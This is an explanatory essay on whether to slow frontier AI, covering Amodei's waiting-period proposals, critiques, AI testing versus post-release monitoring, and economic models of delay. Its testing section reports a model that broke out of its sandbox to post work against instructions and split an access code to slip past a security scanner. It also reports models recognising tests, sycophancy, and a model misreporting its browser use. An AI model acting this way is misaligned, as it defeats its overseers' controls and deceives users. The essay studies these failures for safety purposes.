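Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic over its strategy, some of them arguing that the company has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety concerns, spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

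### Amodei's plan for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing the improvement of AI models, because it had sped up since around that summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei sells the technology and doesn't derive his forecast from any published measurement, but he has better information about unreleased models than nearly anyone else.

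He saw little point in the 2023 calls for a pause because he didn't know what researchers would do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Now, he argues, researchers can study the faults directly, and "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

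Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside companies, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek an understanding with China. Some of this coordination is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is what Armstrong and colleagues' teams would need to do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei therefore wants government support, and he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time. Altman agreed about pacing but said that companies needn't wait for a law or an exemption to begin.

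Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams (2026) summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train advanced models or put them to use internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company.
- A powerful new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to build a more advanced one.
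- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The requirement to assess internal training and use would cover some harms that release rules miss. It also goes further than the draft bill Anthropic took to Congress in October, which would have let a court suspend a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says federal law should mainly set a minimum that state safety rules can exceed.

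For the last principle, he considered limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but preferred to block training and deployment until the safeguards are ready, because a company could then resume work by making its technology safer. Johnson reports that he suggested a federal standards centre could decide when a pause was warranted.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei compares the 60- to 90-day wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it influenced the next one, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. During the 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, but it can use it for safety work.

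The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

He supposes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level. If every generation had to wait for the one before, the total delay would be

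number of generations × length of the wait

The formula gives 84 days for Anthropic's version and 12 to 18 months for the one Amodei wants Congress to require. The longer version would only just reach the lower part of the "extra year or two" he hopes for. A company would probably lose less time than calculated, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

AI companies might be building systems faster than they can control them most of the time. Of the three internal Anthropic models in METR's report, one finished training in July, another around August or September, and the third around September or October, or roughly one every five or six weeks. If each new model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping with research, the next could be ready before that wait ended. A long wait would still keep the newest and least-understood model out of the research, though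 it wouldn't stop an older model from speeding that research up.

This hope is also in tension with Amodei's account of China. If American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, a slowdown of one or two years could erase their lead unless Chinese companies slowed too. He wants talks with China and tighter controls on chips to prevent that. The plan therefore depends on Chinese cooperation or effective export controls, neither of which Anthropic can provide.

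### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second. They want limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and say these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want companies to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

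OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains as a measure of how well a model predicts text. The usual formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word, or part of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure is better. The measure is precise, but it depends on the text used for the test. A developer can also make a model more capable without improving its predictions, for instance by giving it tools or more time to compute an answer. OpenAI accepts that other evaluations are necessary too.

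In the essay, OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether competing developers follow comparable standards, and that it decided to publish its progress on perplexity to help establish a shared measure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know who is ahead may take more risks, which is a reason for some caution about publishing progress. Companies would probably build more trust by showing one another their precautions, which the model doesn't treat as a danger. Tech Trenches points out that the essay proposes no numerical threshold, timetable or body to enforce the limits.

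### Who checks the companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks the industry should not design its own supervision. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit these supervisors because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Evaluators who earn much less than the engineers beside them may also hope for a job at the company they are judging.

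Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog gives one reason to believe the company: the prospectus for its share sale had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Nobody appears to check the 14-day rule in the same way, and Anthropic decides which work counts as forbidden capabilities research and which as permitted safety work.

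Amodei would agree with some of this. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and says that passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts that it will be, because the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was its own much weaker draft. He suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it, which would test the company's intentions much better than a third essay.

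Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. He also expects established companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow. The waiting period might instead hold back the leaders while others catch up, if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's trial does.

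### Too weak, or unnecessary

Other critics want far stricter measures. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI said that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that approving models case by case will fail because nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so a company could get official approval and continue as before.

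Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts they are strong enough. A company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements and revealed very little. Amodei says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large and he believes AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would favour a pause if every relevant country and company took part, and what evidence he has that AI can be built safely.

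A general pause would remove the pressure to cut corners if it bound everyone. But it would stop some research that depends on new models, and Congress would still have to define the intelligence it was banning. The waiting period is much easier to define, but it would allow most of the acceleration that critics fear.

Several powerful people see no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Trump and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express. Trump's White House accord later endorsed outside checks on the companies, however. Trump said the US is "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that companies could manage without a common slowdown, citing a Muse model that Meta had delayed over safety and security concerns.

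Zuckerberg's position has some merit. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that companies can delay a model without being ordered to. An industry-wide rule could hold back developers with good safeguards as well as those with poor ones. But voluntary delay requires a company to notice the danger in time and be willing to lose ground to rivals that don't stop. OpenAI took two months to notice, and since February, Anthropic's policy has made its willingness to delay depend on the size of its lead.

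## What do tests before release and use after release each reveal?

A company can hold back a dangerous model only if it notices the danger in time. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities and behaviour before release. Post-market monitoring means systematically collecting evidence of a product's harms once people are using it. Supporters of early rules rely mostly on testing, and supporters of learning from use rely on monitoring, so both arguments depend on what these methods can find.

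### How a test works

An evaluator tests a model for a danger such as cyberattacks by giving it tasks with clear results, like breaking into a practice network. The evaluator gives the model tools, limits how much computing it may use, runs it several times and counts the successes. The developer can then compare the score with a threshold above which it has promised to strengthen safeguards or not release the model.

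Some tests measure what a model can do when told to try. Others measure what it tends to do unprompted, such as whether it lies about having finished a job. If a model breaks into a practice network during a test of ability, that proves it can. A failure proves much less, because the evaluator may have given the model too little time, poor tools or confusing instructions. The score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of the model's ability.

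### Mythos Preview on a practice network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the British government. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of the Anthropic model that changed Amodei's mind about regulation. In one set of tasks, called capture-the-flag challenges, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

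Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

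Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. At a rate of 30%, a criminal who could make ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The test's more serious limitation is that the network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had got it inside, but AISI could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

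Anthropic cited the model's large increase in capabilities when it limited access to selected partners. The company had also done its own testing, so it is hard to say how much AISI's results influenced that decision. Still, evaluators had found a dangerous ability without needing evidence from criminal use.

The results soon went out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never completed this second network.

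This partly explains a public argument about whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that some early comparisons used a weaker version than the one the partners received. That version was about as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose launch had caused no catastrophe. A test result applies only to the version tested, and a developer can keep improving the model afterwards.

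The partners' use of the model provided evidence that the tests could not. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Yet Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits, so the partners may have found more partly because they searched more. At curl, a heavily audited software project that had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model is much better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is less clear.

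### What tests leave out

AISI's undefended network was easier to attack than a real one would be. A test can also make a product look better than it is, as hospitals found with the sepsis tool. Developers often choose test questions because they are likely to make a model fail. These questions can show that a failure is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

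Tests also miss things because runs are short. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (words and parts of words) that a model can process. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when allowed at least 10 million tokens. When the cap rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated length of cyber task that the best models could complete with 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

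Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token cap cuts off the longest ones first, and these may be the most worrying. More computing doesn't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

Evaluators can also run out of difficult tasks. AISI had only six cyber tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the later version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the low cap. AISI therefore couldn't tell from these tasks how much harder a task the model could solve.

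The third problem is that a model may recognise a test. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), this could distort results in either direction. The model might behave better because someone is judging it, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

*SayDo* (2026) gives some idea of how much suspecting a test changes the behavior of models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. If it suspected a test in half the tasks, the measured rate would be about 32%, lower than the 39% rate without suspicion.

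That comparison does not prove that suspicion made the model safer, because the tasks that looked most artificial may also have had the most obvious dangers. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, guessed that the evaluator wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. The researchers could detect suspicion only when a model wrote it down, and OpenAI's models showed their reasoning too rarely to support a firm conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test recognition the researchers measured.

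### A model that kept trying

OpenAI encountered several of these problems with a model it built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes failures that the company's evaluations missed but employees saw during limited internal use.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest rules, which asked for submissions on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment that should have stopped it from reaching GitHub, and then uploaded its work. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already copied the technique.

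In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access code. The model then split the code into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never received the complete code. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

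OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long jobs and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. It then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

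The replay is weaker evidence than the discovery of the original failures, because OpenAI was checking its safeguards against situations it already knew about. The company concludes that its experience supports releasing systems in steps. That seems right for this model, but the lesson came from a small group of employees whose use the company could watch and stop. A public release would have revealed the same failures, but they could have harmed far more people. Careful monitoring of one system also did not prevent failures elsewhere at OpenAI. Agents in one of its tests had attacked Hugging Face the week before it published this account.

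### Rehearsing a release

Developers can make a test more realistic by basing it on what people actually ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to do this. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write another. An AI grader checks the new answers for misbehaviour, and the share it flags becomes the forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. OpenAI later checks the forecast by applying the same grader to real conversations with the released model.

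Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, evaluated the method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They measured the error in a forecast as

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast)

so a forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 answers has an error of 1.5 if the true figure is 10. The median error was 1.5. Where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts managed 54% on the same categories, which is little better than tossing a coin.

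For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Many of the rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to beat. Developers most need warning about large changes, and the simulation did better than the assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed substantially.

Some models used a web browser as a calculator while telling the user that they were searching for information. The simulation also underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do this, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. They fixed their forecast for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the method after the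 model's release, so the forecast was not a pure prediction.

Recognition was much less of a problem. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and 5.1% of simulated ones, compared with almost 100% of the conversations in some traditional tests. But a realistic setting doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. If a failure has probability *p* in each message, the chance that a sample of *n* messages contains no example of it is

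(1 − p)^n

A sample of one million messages would miss a failure that happens once in 10 million messages about 90% of the time. ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so the same failure would have occurred around 1,800 times a week. OpenAI says it cannot expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on experts who deliberately try to provoke severe failures.

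OpenAI acknowledges that often only the company that built a model has the most informative evidence about its behaviour. When its researchers replaced private conversations with a public collection called WildChat, the average forecast error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. An outside evaluator could therefore make a rougher forecast without a developer's permission to read its users' messages, but would still need access to the unreleased model.

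### Five days of flattery

Tests sometimes miss a problem because nobody thought to look for it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which probably made it more agreeable because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery under control.

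OpenAI's usual tests had gone well, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. The release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The testing had therefore produced a vague warning, and more of the same measurements would not have helped much if the company gave them more weight than its experts' judgement.

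The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from users' reactions that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Many people may have received bad advice over those roughly five days, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many acted on it.

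The old version may not have been safe either. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide two weeks before the update, after months of conversations with ChatGPT in which he discussed killing himself. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company denied responsibility but introduced parental controls in September. Users had quickly noticed that the update made ChatGPT more flattering, but they were much less likely to notice a danger that had always been there and mostly affected people talking to it alone.

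### Three years of companion chatbots

Harm to minors from companion chatbots took far longer to produce a response. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a character and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the company in October 2024, 25 months after the service opened. The same day, the company announced more safety features for minors and a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline.

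More families sued over the following year. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, 38 months after the service opened and 21 months after Sewell's death. Evidence from the lawsuits was also delayed. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023, but her family did not sue until September 2025.

Nobody knows how many deaths the chatbots caused. Teenagers in distress may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, and some might have died even if they had never used one. The company agreed to settle several cases in January 2026, so no court decided what caused the deaths in those cases. But even if the chatbots only contributed to the deaths, the public probably could have learned about the danger with far less harm.

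A test could have revealed some of the danger to children. In April 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that testers posing as teenagers had easily obtained sexual conversations and dangerous advice from Character.AI and similar services. Anyone could have run the same test in 2022. It would have given Character.AI a good reason to keep minors away until it knew more, though it would not have shown what months of attachment do to a lonely child, since few evaluations last that long.

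OpenAI corrected the GPT-4o update within days because the change was sudden, visible to nearly everyone and easy to reverse. The companion chatbots harmed children gradually and in private, and parents often didn't know what their children were discussing with them. The company behind them was also selling long conversations, so it had less reason to treat a child's heavy use as a warning.

### A dispute that use has not settled

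Even when AI is widely used, people can be unsure whether it is having a large effect. Four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagree about whether AI is reducing employment among young workers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied this with records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. In their August 2026 update, the young workers' employment was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

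Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and at around the same time technology companies stopped the rapid hiring of the pandemic years and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. All three could have reduced hiring in the same jobs. The Stanford economists compared workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of a general hiring freeze, and found a similar pattern outside the technology industry. But a firm that needs to save money may cut its junior programmers first, and comparing workers within a firm would not fully separate those cuts from the effect of AI.

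The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly, because the gap began to open when few companies had adopted the new tools. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records and found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. This is good evidence about people who already had jobs in 2023 and 2024, but weaker evidence about American graduates who were not hired.

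The dispute persists because nobody can observe how many young people would have found work without AI. ChatGPT reached almost every country at once, though Italy's ban created a temporary comparison group. Records of when each firm adopted AI and whom it hired before and after would help, but employers hold them and have little reason to publish them.

### What doctors learn after approval

Medicines show how much even strict testing can miss. In a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They tracked the drugs until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years.

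New safety problems affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%, according to the study's abstract, which is reproduced in the PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Half of these drugs had their first problem within 4.2 years of approval. The researchers counted 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals.

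Few of these drugs were withdrawn. The FDA left most of them on sale and changed the advice on how to use them, so the 32% is not the share of drugs that it should have rejected. A warning is also a sign that monitoring works, and a country that monitored drugs less carefully would have recorded fewer problems.

Drug trials miss side effects for the same reasons that AI tests miss failures. MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the earlier formula, a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,000. A longer trial would catch more of the side effects that take time to appear, but patients would have to wait longer for the drug.

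Problems were about twice as common among drugs that had received accelerated approval, which allows a drug to be sold with less complete evidence of its benefits. In a later study of cancer drugs, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 drugs (69%) had a safety action after approval. This figure is not comparable with the 32% in Downing's study, because most of the actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on a label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. By their definition, the figure would be at most 12 of 52 (23%).

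A pill also stays the same after approval, so doctors can keep learning about it for decades. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of releasing it, and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after 21 months. If a chatbot's problems took 4.2 years to appear, the company would have replaced the model long before anyone found them. AI monitoring therefore has to work much faster than drug monitoring, or follow a user's exposure across many versions.

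### Matching the method to the harm

Testing before release is best at finding sudden, severe harm that someone could cause on purpose, because an evaluator can ask the model to cause it under controlled conditions. Testing can also find common misbehaviour with little effort, provided that someone has thought to look for it. It is poor at finding harm that develops slowly, since nobody can run a two-year test before each release, and at finding rare accidents caused by unusual combinations of circumstances.

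Use after release reveals common problems quickly when the change is sudden and people can see which product caused it. With enough users, rare accidents will also occur, but someone has to find a few cases among billions of messages and connect them to the model. Slow harm to individuals may come to light only through a lawsuit. If harm is spread thinly across a population, as with fewer jobs for graduates, no victim can identify it from personal experience, and only comparing groups of people can reveal it.

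Evidence for such comparisons is scarce. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised system to track AI's harms, with independent verification. Without standard definitions, one company might count a conversation about suicide as an incident while another counted only a death. A company that reported its failures honestly would also look worse than one that hid them if nobody verified the reports.

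Such a system would also need to record how much people use each product. Ten reported injuries could be alarming for a small companion app but could mean that ChatGPT is unusually safe. The FDA had this problem with voluntary reports of side effects, which don't show how many people took the drug. It now also uses Sentinel, which searches the insurance and medical records of millions of patients and can compare those who took a drug with those who did not.

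An equivalent for AI would raise harder privacy questions, because a record of someone's conversations can reveal more than a list of prescriptions. Officials could begin with less intrusive figures, such as how many minors use a product, how long they use it and how often the product detects a user in crisis. Auditors could check these figures against a company's own records without publishing anyone's messages. None of this would give early warning of an engineered epidemic or an attack on a payment system, because a system that counts harms can record them only after they happen.

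## When is it better to wait than to release and learn?

Testing an AI tool before release misses some harms, and so does observing its use afterward. A government deciding whether to delay a new tool therefore needs to compare what it would learn by waiting with what it would learn by letting people use the tool. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, first for land use and more recently for AI. Their models help identify which facts would justify a delay, though they can't establish whether a particular tool is safe.

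### Option value

If a government waits to dam a valley, it can still build the dam later, but if it builds now, it can't get the valley back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this difference makes waiting more valuable when people will learn more in the meantime, even if the government isn't averse to risk.

Economists call this extra value "option value", or "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea with a similar name. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says it requires an uncertain outcome, an irreversible decision and an opportunity to learn more. A delay in which nobody learns anything has no option value, however serious the danger. According to *Information and the concept of option value*, option value can't exceed the value of the information to the decision as a whole, so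 waiting for an uninformative test is worth little.

### A tool that might be harmful

Suppose an AI tool produces 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it also does 80 units of harm per period, and at the start nobody knows whether it does. Benefits and harms in the second period count as much as those in the first. Releasing the tool to everyone for one period is worth, on average,

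10 − 0.2 × 80 = −6

If that release reveals any harm and the government can withdraw the tool, people will use it in the second period only if it is safe. That period is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The same method gives the value of the other choices:

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, withdrawn if harmful | −6 | 8 | 2 |
| Full release that nobody can withdraw | −6 | −6 | −12 |
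| Waiting and learning nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting for a perfect test | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| A pilot with 10% of users that reveals any harm | −0.6 | 8 | 7.4 |

If the government waits and learns nothing, releasing the tool in the second period would still lose 6 on average, so it should never release the tool, and waiting is worth zero. The pilot does almost as well as the perfect test because it exposes only a tenth of the users and so loses only a tenth as much as a full release.

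Waiting can be right even for a tool that looks beneficial on average, which is the point Arrow and Fisher made about the valley. If the chance of harm were 10%, each period of use would be worth 10 − 8 = 2, so an irreversible release would be worth 4 over two periods. Waiting for the perfect test, and releasing only if the tool passes, would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The ranking depends heavily on the quality of the test. Suppose it misses half of all harmful tools. The tool is then safe with probability 0.8, harmful but undetected with probability 0.1, and correctly rejected with probability 0.1. Releasing it if it passes is worth

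0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 80) = 8 − 7 = 1

That is less than the 2 from a full release with withdrawal. Waiting is the better choice only if the test catches more than four in seven harmful tools.

A pilot can also go badly wrong if the harm doesn't depend on the number of users. For instance, one person in a small trial might use a model to start an epidemic. If the pilot causes the whole harm of 80, it is worth

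1 − 0.2 × 80 + 8 = 1 − 16 + 8 = −7

A full release would still be worth 2, since it risks the same harm for ten times the benefit. But this holds only if withdrawing the tool ends the harm. An epidemic would continue after the tool was withdrawn, so the full release would again be worth −12.

### The case for gradual adoption

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. Acemoglu signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, according to an article by the economist Joshua Gans in Business & Finance.

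In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) divide the economy into many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which might find it impossible to give up ChatGPT even if it clearly harmed learning.

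If a disaster is going to happen, it arrives at a random time, so every quiet year makes one less likely. When the initial chance is *μ* and a coming disaster arrives at rate *λ*, the chance that remains after *t* quiet years is

μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ)

In their numerical example, *μ* is 20% and a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, so *λ* is 0.05. The remaining chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch once

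gain from switching now > current risk of a disaster × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck

Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until the risk is very low. If damages are one to five times a sector's output, the chance of getting stuck with the new technology is 50%, and that technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. Under this rule, even the sector with the least to lose should wait about 18 years.

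If the new technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. More of the benefits also come in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. This result applies only to sectors where the damage would exceed the benefit. In other sectors, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

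The 40 years is the result of an example, not a forecast or a target. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about all such figures. Their example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so little is lost by waiting in the early years. A hospital that could save lives with a tool today would lose much more by waiting.

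Their model is more useful for explaining why companies might adopt AI too fast. A company that suffers only part of the damage will switch too early, and the most dangerous sectors may even switch first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption without correcting this order. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could correct it, if regulators have some idea which sectors those are.

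### The case for learning from use

Gans (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by changing the assumption about how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning" and considers what happens if only real use reveals the harm.

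His model has two periods, like the example above. If the tool is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of people who adopt it. Full adoption always reveals the harm. When the government can withdraw the tool, and benefits in the second period count *δ* times as much as in the first, full release is worthwhile if

chance of harm < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where *b* is the benefit and *d* the harm. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its own proof give a plus.) With *b* = 10, *d* = 80 and *δ* = 1, the limit is about 22%. A tool with a 20% chance of harm is therefore worth releasing to everyone, although it loses 6 in the first period, because people learn whether to keep it.

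Small pilots do badly under this assumption. A 10% pilot would reveal a harmful tool only 10% of the time. If no harm appeared, the chance that the tool was harmful would fall only from 20% to about 18%, which is still too high for a wider release. The pilot would therefore cause a loss of 0.6 without changing the decision. Releasing the tool to learn about it would be better than never releasing it only if at least 75% of people adopted it in the first period.

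That is probably too pessimistic about pilots for many faults. Ten per cent of ChatGPT's users in late 2025 was about 80 million people a week, enough to find common failures and many rare ones. Finding such faults depends on how many people use the tool, rather than on their share of the population. Gans's assumption suits harms that depend on widespread use, such as fewer jobs for graduates.

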